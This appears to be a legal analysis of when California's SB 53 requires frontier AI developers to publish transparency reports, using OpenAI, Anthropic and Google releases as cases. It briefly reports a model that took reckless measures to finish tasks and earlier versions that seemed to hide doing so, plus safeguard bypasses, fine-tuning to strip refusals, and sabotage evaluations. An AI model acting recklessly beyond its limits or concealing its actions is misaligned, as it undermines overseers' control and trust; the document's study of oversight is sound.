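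If GPT-5.3-Codex exceeds the Act's compute threshold, OpenAI had to publish a transparency report whether the model counted as new or as a modified version of an earlier one. A new frontier model always needs a report, and a modified version needs one if the modification is substantial. This modification would be substantial under any sensible test, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could automate whole cyberattacks, but could not rule it out.

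For a release with smaller changes, the label could matter a great deal. A developer can argue that a modified version is not substantially modified, but it cannot make that argument about a new model. The label also affects the compute count, because a model built on GPT-5.2 includes all the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5.2, while a separately trained model must pass the threshold on its own.

### What OpenAI tested again

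The card covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research skills and sabotage, along with ordinary harmful content. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessors on biology and no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on AI research. The table gives coding, computer use, cybersecurity and sabotage results from the launch post and the card.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
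|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges, launch post | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | Not given | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (complete attacks on a simulated network) | 47% | 53% | 80% |
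| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Apollo Research: sabotage (maximum 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Whether GPT-5.3-Codex seems substantially changed could depend on which score one looks at. Its software engineering score barely moved, while its score for operating a computer rose by more than 26 points. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5.2 on two kinds of attack, but the comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the models with different supporting software.

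OpenAI's two documents give different impressions even on the same kind of test. The launch post shows a ten-point gain on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The card reports "no material change in peak CTF performance" since GPT-5.2-Codex. The two results probably use different measures. The card counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which can hide improvements in reliability.

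The measured gain also depends on which problems are in the test. Cyber Range has 15 scenarios, and a model passes one if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight, a gap of 27 percentage points. But OpenAI had just added four harder scenarios, and on the 11 older ones the models passed ten and eight, a gap of 18 points. Adding harder scenarios was reasonable, since the older set left little room to measure improvement. Still, a developer that had promised a new report after a 20-point gain would have to publish one if it used the full set but not if it used only the older scenarios.

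OpenAI relied on thresholds for capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and Cyber Range rather than on the size of any single gain, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only three points higher on that test, so a rule requiring a large jump there would have missed the change that OpenAI considered most important.

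Outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the monitor that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests, but they used older models, ranging from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model could change the results, though probably not by much. Reusing such results for a new model is sensible when the safeguard is separate from the model, provided the developer discloses the reuse, as OpenAI did.

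The Act requires large developers to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the card does so by describing their tests. The card does not mention SB 53 or list the languages the model supports, which the Act also requires. OpenAI may have published the missing details elsewhere on its website.

### The dispute over safeguards

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The Act requires large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misalignment once a model reached High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

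OpenAI answered that those safeguards apply only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. It said that neither its substitute tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards.

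The critics disputed OpenAI's safeguards. They did not accuse it of failing to publish a report, and they relied heavily on the one it published. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) sets out the Midas Project's case and cites page 29 of the card, where OpenAI discusses the measures it took. The launch post had already disclosed the High rating, but not OpenAI's interpretation of the framework or its admission that it lacked a robust test for autonomy. Without the card, outsiders would have known that the model was potentially dangerous but would have had much less evidence about how OpenAI had responded.

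Newsletter writer thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* concludes that OpenAI appears to have violated the Act, but notes that the law is punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A company that expects the same treatment has an incentive to call its next update insubstantial and publish no card.

### How the Act counts compute

SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the card only if GPT-5.3-Codex is a frontier model, which depends on its training compute, a figure OpenAI has not released. Section 22757.11(i)(2) counts both the compute for the original training run and the compute for later training by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The models in this table are invented, and in each case a frontier developer or would-be frontier developer trains the model itself and then releases it.

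| Hypothetical model | Earlier compute | Added compute | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25, reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Becomes a frontier model; report required |
| B | 9.95 × 10^25 | 10^24, fine-tuning | 1.005 × 10^26 | Becomes a frontier model; report required |
| C | 4 × 10^26 | 10^24, fine-tuning | 4.01 × 10^26 | Already a frontier model; report required only if the modification is substantial |
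| D | 3 × 10^25 | None | 3 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model; no report |

Model A, the earlier example, passes the threshold during reinforcement learning. Customers may have used the previous version for a year, but the Act did not cover it.

Models B and C receive the same amount of fine-tuning, but only B automatically needs a report. This is odd if B's fine-tuning just made it more polite while C's removed its refusals to help with biological weapons. C's fine-tuning added a quarter of one percent to the compute it had already used, and that figure is very weak evidence of how its behavior changed. The compute count determines whether the Act covers a model. Once a model is covered, the developer has to use other evidence to decide whether a modification is substantial.

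The developer of Model D has no duty to report, however capable the model is. It could add another 7 × 10^25 operations and still have no duty, because the total would be exactly 10^26 and the Act applies only above that. Lawmakers deliberately excluded models below the threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the exclusion among the changes made to address opposition to the bill. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

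### Which released models exceed the threshold

Published accounts disagree about whether any model had passed 10^26 when the Act was new. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that outside analysts put a few models above that threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon. They placed the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek below it, even though US government testing had found those models far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

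By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It also counts five to eight companies as already covered. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. Five to eight companies could all have started such runs without finishing them, but that is implausible if the threshold is hundreds or thousands of times larger than any current run.

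Carnegie's account is more credible. It fits the later estimate, cited by Mondaq, that a handful of models had passed the threshold. It also fits how quickly large clusters can reach 10^26 operations. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would need about 116 days, so one with 100,000 similar chips would need about 12.

Still, Carnegie's account relies on outside estimates and identifies developers rather than particular models. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it complied with SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered but doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex is above the threshold. The model probably is, given its place in OpenAI's product line, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider confirm this.

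### Whether every fine-tune needs a report

The compute rule covers "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." This wording treats all fine-tuning as material. If "material" and "substantial" mean roughly the same thing, the developer of Model C could not avoid a report by arguing that it used little compute.

The reply is that this phrase only governs how to count compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats it as part of the compute threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise ties it to cumulative compute. Neither was addressing the argument about reporting, so they show only that lawyers naturally read the phrase this way.

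Section 22757.12(a)(6), which requires large developers to publish a test for substantial modification, better supports the reply. If every fine-tuning run counted as a substantial modification, developers would not need the test for the most common way of changing a model. They would need it only for changes made without training, such as new filters, and the Legislature seems unlikely to have written the requirement for those alone.

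The most workable reading counts all fine-tuning toward the compute threshold and treats whether the modified version differs enough to need a report as a separate question. A developer might instead read "material" to mean that only important fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. That would defeat the argument for universal reporting, but it would also let a company divide its training into ten runs of 10^25 operations, call each one immaterial, and leave all of them out of the total. The word "any" also weighs against that reading.

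### Specialized versions

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) describes the model as "a version of GPT-5.2 further optimized for agentic coding," with significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI released it on December 18, 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, so the Act did not apply. If OpenAI had released it in January, it would have had to decide whether the optimization was a substantial modification, which can be difficult to determine.

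Most of the later test results suggest it was not. GPT-5.2-Codex scored within two points of GPT-5.2 on the coding and computer-use tests in the table, and slightly lower on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI's claim of much stronger cybersecurity skills suggests otherwise, although it is unclear from the launch post which earlier model OpenAI was comparing it with.

The stronger reason for a report comes from a biology test. OpenAI asked its models obscure questions about the practical steps in making a biological threat. GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3%. This does not prove that the coding version was more dangerous in use, because the pattern appeared on only one test and OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model. But a reader of GPT-5.2's report alone would have had no reason to expect such a large drop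 in refusals from a version optimized for programming. Before deciding that no report was necessary, OpenAI would have needed to check whether the drop also occurred in the finished product.

Soon after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a specialized version that trades some ability for speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* calls it "a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex." The post's only safety information is one short paragraph, which states that Codex-Spark received the same safety training as OpenAI's main models and that, according to standard tests, it had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. The post gives no test scores in either area and does not mention outside evaluators.

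Whether that was enough depends partly on how OpenAI made Codex-Spark. If it trained a separate small model on GPT-5.3-Codex's answers, the larger model's compute would probably not count under the Act, and Codex-Spark could fall below the threshold. If it cut down GPT-5.3-Codex's weights and trained the smaller model further, all the earlier compute would count. thezvi judged that Codex-Spark seemed to be a distinct model, but its speed and lower scores fit either method.

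If Codex-Spark is above the threshold, OpenAI could fairly argue that a weaker version with the same safety training raises no risk that the earlier card left out. But the changes are not trivial, since the model is smaller and handles only text. If the release did require a report, the post would probably be inadequate, because it omits the role of outside evaluators. Calling the release a "research preview" would not help much, because OpenAI offered it to paying ChatGPT Pro subscribers, most of whom presumably wanted to write software, not evaluate the model. The exception for development and evaluation better fits the few companies that received early access so that OpenAI could study how they would use the model in their products.

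A developer could also fine-tune a version for security professionals that answers requests the ordinary model refuses. This version could need a report even if its scores did not change, because anyone who obtained it could do more harm with it. Limiting it to vetted customers would not avoid the duty, since the Act counts release to a single third party as deployment. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI instead kept one model, let most users access its cybersecurity abilities under monitoring, and required people who frequently used the riskier abilities to verify their identities. The same system card describes both the model's abilities and these access rules.

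### When another company does the fine-tuning

Suppose a laboratory uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model and publishes its weights. A small company downloads them, uses 10^24 more operations to remove the model's refusals, and offers the result to the public. The modified model is still a frontier model in any ordinary sense, and the modification is clearly substantial, but probably nobody has to publish a transparency report for it.

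The small company is probably not a frontier developer, because only its own compute counts and it used a hundredth of the threshold. The laboratory does not have to publish a new transparency report because it did not deploy the modified version. California has no equivalent of the European guidance under which an outside company can take on a developer's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute.

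The counterargument that the company inherits the laboratory's compute is weak, because the definition of a frontier developer has a separate condition about the person's computing power. That condition would have little effect if a company could meet it by downloading a model.

The answer is less clear if the company doing the fine-tuning has also trained a large model of its own. That makes it a frontier developer, and subdivision (c) requires a report when "a frontier developer" deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model." This wording does not limit the duty to models the company trained from the start. The company could argue that the Act makes it a frontier developer only "with respect to" the model on which it used the compute. The argument for a report is still stronger than if the company merely hosted someone else's model, because it made the changes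 and is in the best position to test them.

Many businesses fine-tune models without receiving the weights. A customer uploads examples, the laboratory trains a custom version on its own computers, and the customer pays to use it. The laboratory is a frontier developer and is making a modified model available to a third party. So the Act, read literally, requires it to publish a report for each custom version that differs substantially from the original, even though the customer chose the examples. A laboratory with thousands of these customers could reasonably object that this would make useful reports hard to find among trivial ones.

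The practical solution is to assess the risks of fine-tuning before offering it as a service. The Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification," so the laboratory's first report should address what customers could do by fine-tuning the model. For example, the laboratory could test whether fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples removes the model's refusals, screen customers' uploads, and summarize the results. Custom versions within the tested range would then need no separate report, because the original would still describe their risks accurately. Assessing these risks in advance is even more important when a laboratory publishes weights, since it cannot screen later changes and the companies making those changes will usually have no duty to report.

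## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: limited release and changed safeguards

A developer can change what people can do with a model without training it further, by changing its safeguards or who may use it. Anthropic did both in 2026 with its Mythos and Fable models, a tier above its Opus models. It first released Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organizations. It then released two pairs of models, each consisting of a Fable model and a Mythos model with the same weights. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for vetted users.

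### The releases from April to September

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model the same day. In the system card, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. It was instead using the model in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program with a limited set of partners. Anthropic said it gave access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

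Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on June 9. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model" with the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity or biology in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Existing Preview users could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

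| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What changed | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Glasswing partners: Mythos Preview | New model | System card and alignment risk update |
| June 9 | Everyone: Fable 5. Glasswing partners: Mythos 5 | New weights, with different safeguards for each model | Joint system card and launch post |
| June 11 | Same | One Fable 5 safeguard | Amended system card |
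| June 12 | No customers | Access | Statement |
| June 26–30 | Some US organizations: Mythos 5 | Access | Post on June 30 |
| July 1 | Everyone: Fable 5 | Access, and a new cybersecurity classifier | Same post, updated |
| August 7 | Same | Narrower biology safeguards on Fable 5 | Post |
| September 1 | Everyone: Fable 5.1. Vetted users: Mythos 5.1 | New weights, and some looser cybersecurity safeguards | Joint system card |

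### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "deploy"

SB 53 can require a report even for a model that some observers don't regard as released. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote on April 7 that Anthropic "didn't release" Mythos Preview that day. But access for a single third party is enough under the law, and the Glasswing partners were third parties even though Anthropic selected them. Anthropic therefore had to publish a report unless the primary purpose of their access was to develop or evaluate the model.

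There is a reasonable argument that it was. Anthropic called the model a preview, limited it to a small group, and wrote that the card's findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards. A company that gives a dangerous model to security experts first can also learn a lot about how the model fails. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

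The argument against applying the exception is stronger. The partners used the Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Willison wrote that the Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also set a price for the Preview that was more than twice what it later charged for Mythos 5. The exception covers developing or evaluating "the frontier model," so it does not clearly cover lessons for later models.

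The Act does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the recipient's matters, but the result here is probably the same either way. The partners wanted to secure their software, and according to Willison, Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. So Anthropic probably deployed the model on April 7, and its system card met the deadline.

The early trials of Fable 5 are a harder case. No report on the model existed when several companies tested it before June 9. Anthropic says the payments company Stripe used it to complete a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. If Stripe kept the result, it gained considerable commercial value from a model that had no report.

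Anthropic could reply that nobody can properly evaluate a coding model without real code, and that the companies reported their results. That reply is convincing for a short trial, because the word "primary" allows some incidental benefit. It would be much weaker if the trial had lasted six months and the companies had paid the normal price.

Other developers may face the same question. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

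Third parties can also use a model indirectly, through a product. In September, Anthropic limited direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use the model through Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs. These customers cannot ask the model whatever they like, but they are still third parties using it. A developer that put an unreported model inside such a narrow product would probably be deploying it.

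### Models used only inside a company

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview well before its partners did. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the system card, the company began using an early version internally on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had used the model quite broadly, often with less frequent human interaction than with earlier models. In rare cases, the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

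The Act did not require a public report during those six weeks, because internal use is not deployment. The release to Glasswing partners created the duty to publish one.

Some models may never require a transparency report. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Readers can see the model's output but cannot use the model, so publishing the manuscripts does not count as deployment. OpenAI therefore has no duty to publish a transparency report on that model, however capable it is. Any summaries of internal risks that it sends to the state need not be public.

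The position would change if OpenAI gave outside mathematicians access to the model. If the mathematicians only checked its abilities, the evaluation exception would apply. If they mainly used it on their own research problems, OpenAI would have roughly the same difficulty Anthropic had with Glasswing.

### Whether changing safeguards modifies the model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day with one card, so it did not have to decide whether one was a modified version of the other. Suppose it had released only Fable 5 in June and then offered the same model without its cybersecurity classifiers in October. The October release would have needed a report only if removing the classifiers produced a "substantially modified version" of Fable 5.

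If the model is only its weights, no report would be required. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model and the classifiers as separate AI systems. The Act's distinction between a model and "other software" supports this reading. It is also easy to apply, since a developer knows whether it has changed the weights and would not have to assess every adjustment to a filter.

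The problem with this reading is that it would let Anthropic switch off all of Fable 5's classifiers for every user without publishing anything new. Yet Anthropic wrote in the June card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work.

Weights and safeguards are also hard to separate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that some of the model's defenses come from training it to decline dangerous requests. Weakening that training would change the weights, while switching off a classifier would not, even if both let through the same requests.

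Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that would have been even harder to classify. In the first version of the June card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic described hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. The methods could include steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations as it runs, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. On June 11, it replaced them with a visible switch to an Opus model. Under the weights-based reading, whether this replacement changed the model could depend on which hidden method Anthropic had been using, which users had no way to know.

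The alternative is to judge a change by its effect on risk. Safeguards would then count because customers receive a complete system and the report must summarize the developer's assessment of that system's risks. The Act's definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" allows this reading. Anthropic's naming also supports it, since the launch post states that the safeguards "are what distinguish the two models."

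Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests such as developing exploits (working methods of using a software flaw in an attack). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed those requests to Opus 4.8. For a user interested in hacking, removing the classifiers would therefore matter about as much as replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5.

Under the risk-based reading, small filter adjustments would not require a new report, because the statute covers only models that are "substantially" modified. That limit resolves most of the objection developers would raise, which is that they adjust filters constantly and cannot reassess catastrophic risk each time. The risk-based reading is better when a developer removes a major safeguard, since the published risk summary would otherwise describe a protection that no longer exists. But a court could reasonably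 decide that the statute covers only changes to the model and that a filter is not part of the model.

### Giving more people the same model

In June, Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos 5 by letting more cybersecurity organizations apply and by giving some biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. The launch post calls the researchers' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so the product name doesn't reliably indicate which safeguards a customer has.

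Under the weights-based reading, neither plan would require a new report. Under the risk-based reading, the biology version could require one because it combines safeguards in a way Anthropic had not offered before. The June card probably covered that version already, since Anthropic had tested the model's biological abilities without safeguards and had described the planned access program.

Admitting more organizations can affect risk even when the model's weights and safeguards stay the same. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the Preview, it added two risks because Fable 5 would put the underlying model into general use. The model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Neither risk had been in scope when only selected partners had the Preview.

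Yet it is hard to call a model a "modified version" just because 10,000 organizations can use it instead of 50. This appears to be a gap in the Act. A developer could publish a report that relies heavily on the careful vetting of its first customers, then open the same model to everyone without publishing another. Neither Anthropic's voluntary trigger, which depends on greater capability, nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require a second report.

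A developer can avoid the problem by assessing the wider release in its first report. If it expects to release the model to the public in three months, it can state which risks it controls by vetting users and what will replace the vetting. Otherwise, it could address the problem only by voluntarily publishing an update.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a US export control directive on June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available. The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

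Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic investigated and found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in that conclusion.

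Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Restoring access probably counted as deployment, but deployment alone does not require a report. Fable 5 was no longer new, and Anthropic did not announce any change to its weights, so the only apparent modification was the classifier. That did not modify the model under the weights-based reading, and it probably was not a substantial modification under the risk-based reading, because it blocked one narrow way around the safeguards and left the June assessment broadly accurate.

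Learning something new about a model does not modify it, and the release trigger does not require a new report whenever new evidence appears. This counts against the best argument for a new report, which rests on what the bypass revealed. Anthropic had written in the June card that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, and the government took the Amazon finding seriously enough to halt access. Anthropic handled later evidence about risk through its voluntary reporting. It said in its August Risk Report that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about the danger of misaligned AI, and the September card accordingly rates that risk as low rather than very low.

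Anthropic published the June 30 post for the return. It covers the bypass, the company's tests, the new classifier and the drawbacks for users. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

As of July 22, Anthropic had not recorded any of this in the system card's changelog. The latest entry, from June 25, covered corrections such as fixing a broken link. Anthropic had amended the card on June 11 when it replaced the hidden safeguard, so it already had a practical way to record such changes. It probably complied with the Act, but anyone who read only the changelog would not have learned that the company had withdrawn the model and changed its defenses. Another entry with a link to the post would have informed them.

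### Looser safeguards in August and September

The July classifier made Fable 5 more restrictive. In August, Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards without changing its name. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Anthropic presented the change as a reduction in false alarms, such as those triggered by questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

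If the 850 newly answered requests were all harmless, the June risk assessment still held and no reading of the Act would require a new report. But the percentage cannot show that they were harmless, because even one answer could matter if it helped someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had originally blocked most biology requests because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection was enough. Deciding whether the August change was substantial would require knowing how many dangerous research requests the new safeguards let through, compared with the old ones.

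The September release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was much easier to classify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the pair as configurations of "a new large language model," so the Act required a report despite the small change in version number. Anthropic published the card on the day of the release.

Anthropic loosened some cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1. All users can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says they cannot use it to develop exploits. Because the safeguards changed along with the weights, the September card had to cover both. If Anthropic had made the same change to Fable 5 in August, its duty to report would have depended on whether safeguards are part of the model.

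Anthropic also comes closer to acknowledging the legal duty in the September card. Its section on usage policy names California's Act, which the corresponding section of the June card does not. Anthropic now promises a system card "alongside each model release," whereas in June it promised one with each "major" release. Neither promise clearly covers a change to safeguards alone.

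## Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-6 Astra: new reasoning modes and scaffolds

A developer can make a model more capable without retraining it, by changing how it works through a problem. In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode, and its score on a well-known puzzle test rose sharply. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on another test on the same day because the testers ran it with different supporting software, or scaffolds. SB 53 does not mention reasoning modes or scaffolds, so whether they can produce a "substantially modified version" depends on what counts as a model under the Act.

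### How capability rises without new weights

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer can raise the limit on how much they write. On a hard problem, the extra steps give the model more chances to detect a mistake.

A scaffold can also run many attempts at once and keep the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent and something can reliably recognize a correct answer, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of success and 100 attempts give 99%. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program. It works much less well when checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment, or when one failed attempt would alert the target of a cyberattack.

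Tools let the model search the web or run code instead of guessing. Memory matters most in long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a task exceeds that limit, the scaffold can delete the oldest text or have the model summarize it, which developers call compaction. A scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of a model, with one planning and others doing or checking the work.

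None of these methods requires new weights, but developers often train models to use them well, so one release may include both new weights and a new method. Only training compute counts toward the Act's threshold, so a mode that uses 100 times as much compute on each question adds nothing to the total.

### The Deep Think upgrade

Google announced an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think on February 12, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets 'major upgrade' aimed at practical applications* (2026). Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, calls it a major upgrade to a "specialized reasoning mode" and does not call it a new model. Google AI Ultra subscribers got it that day, and selected researchers, engineers and businesses could apply for access through Google's API. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles.

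A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the model as "the upgraded core intelligence" that made the Deep Think results possible, and SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) reported that this core had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. Google has since relabeled the February Deep Think release, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists the same 84.6% under the new name and states that the mode runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. So Deep Think subscribers were apparently using a new underlying model from February 12, a week before Google announced it.

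| Model or mode | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, earlier preview | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| Deep Think, February 2026 upgrade | 84.6% |

The preview score comes from *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, which notes that Deep Think cost about 100 times as much to run as Gemini 3 Pro. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* gives the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

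The February upgrade scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and most of that gain came from the new underlying model. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think added the other 7.5 points, compared with 14 on the older model. This split is approximate because Google may have changed the mode as well as the model.

### What Google published and when

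Google's announcement on February 12 mentioned no safety tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, asked publicly whether he had missed a system card. The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes him and gives a second-hand account of Google's reply. According to that account, Google did not think the added capability triggered any requirement under its own safety framework, but it had run extra safety tests and would share them soon.

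Google had handled earlier versions of Deep Think differently. The previous generation had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on August 1, 2025. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that this card described a comprehensive safety review. Google also held back the first Gemini 3 version for safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

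The promised results appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The card is dated only by month, but TechInformed quoted it when covering the February 19 rollout, so Google probably published it with the model. The card reports a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro "focusing on Deep Think mode." For more detail on the tests and safeguards, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the older model.

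Nobody seems to have complained publicly that the release violated SB 53, and the comment from Calvin that the post quotes does not mention the Act. But Google gave paying subscribers access to Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 12, though only through Deep Think. If the Act required a report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was due that day, not a week later. This holds whether or not a reasoning mode can modify a model, because the underlying model had also changed. It does assume that Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeds the compute threshold, which Google has not confirmed, and that Google had not published the required information elsewhere.

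### Google's own test

Google could answer that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not a substantial modification of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's current test for this is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, two months after the Deep Think upgrade. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not written a separate compliance framework, so the *Frontier Safety Framework* presumably serves that purpose for SB 53.

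Google's wording is closer to the Act's than OpenAI's or Anthropic's is. For later versions of a model, Google considers whether it has made "a substantial modification" that requires it to assess dangerous capabilities again. It must reassess if the version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance compared with the last fully assessed version, and if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

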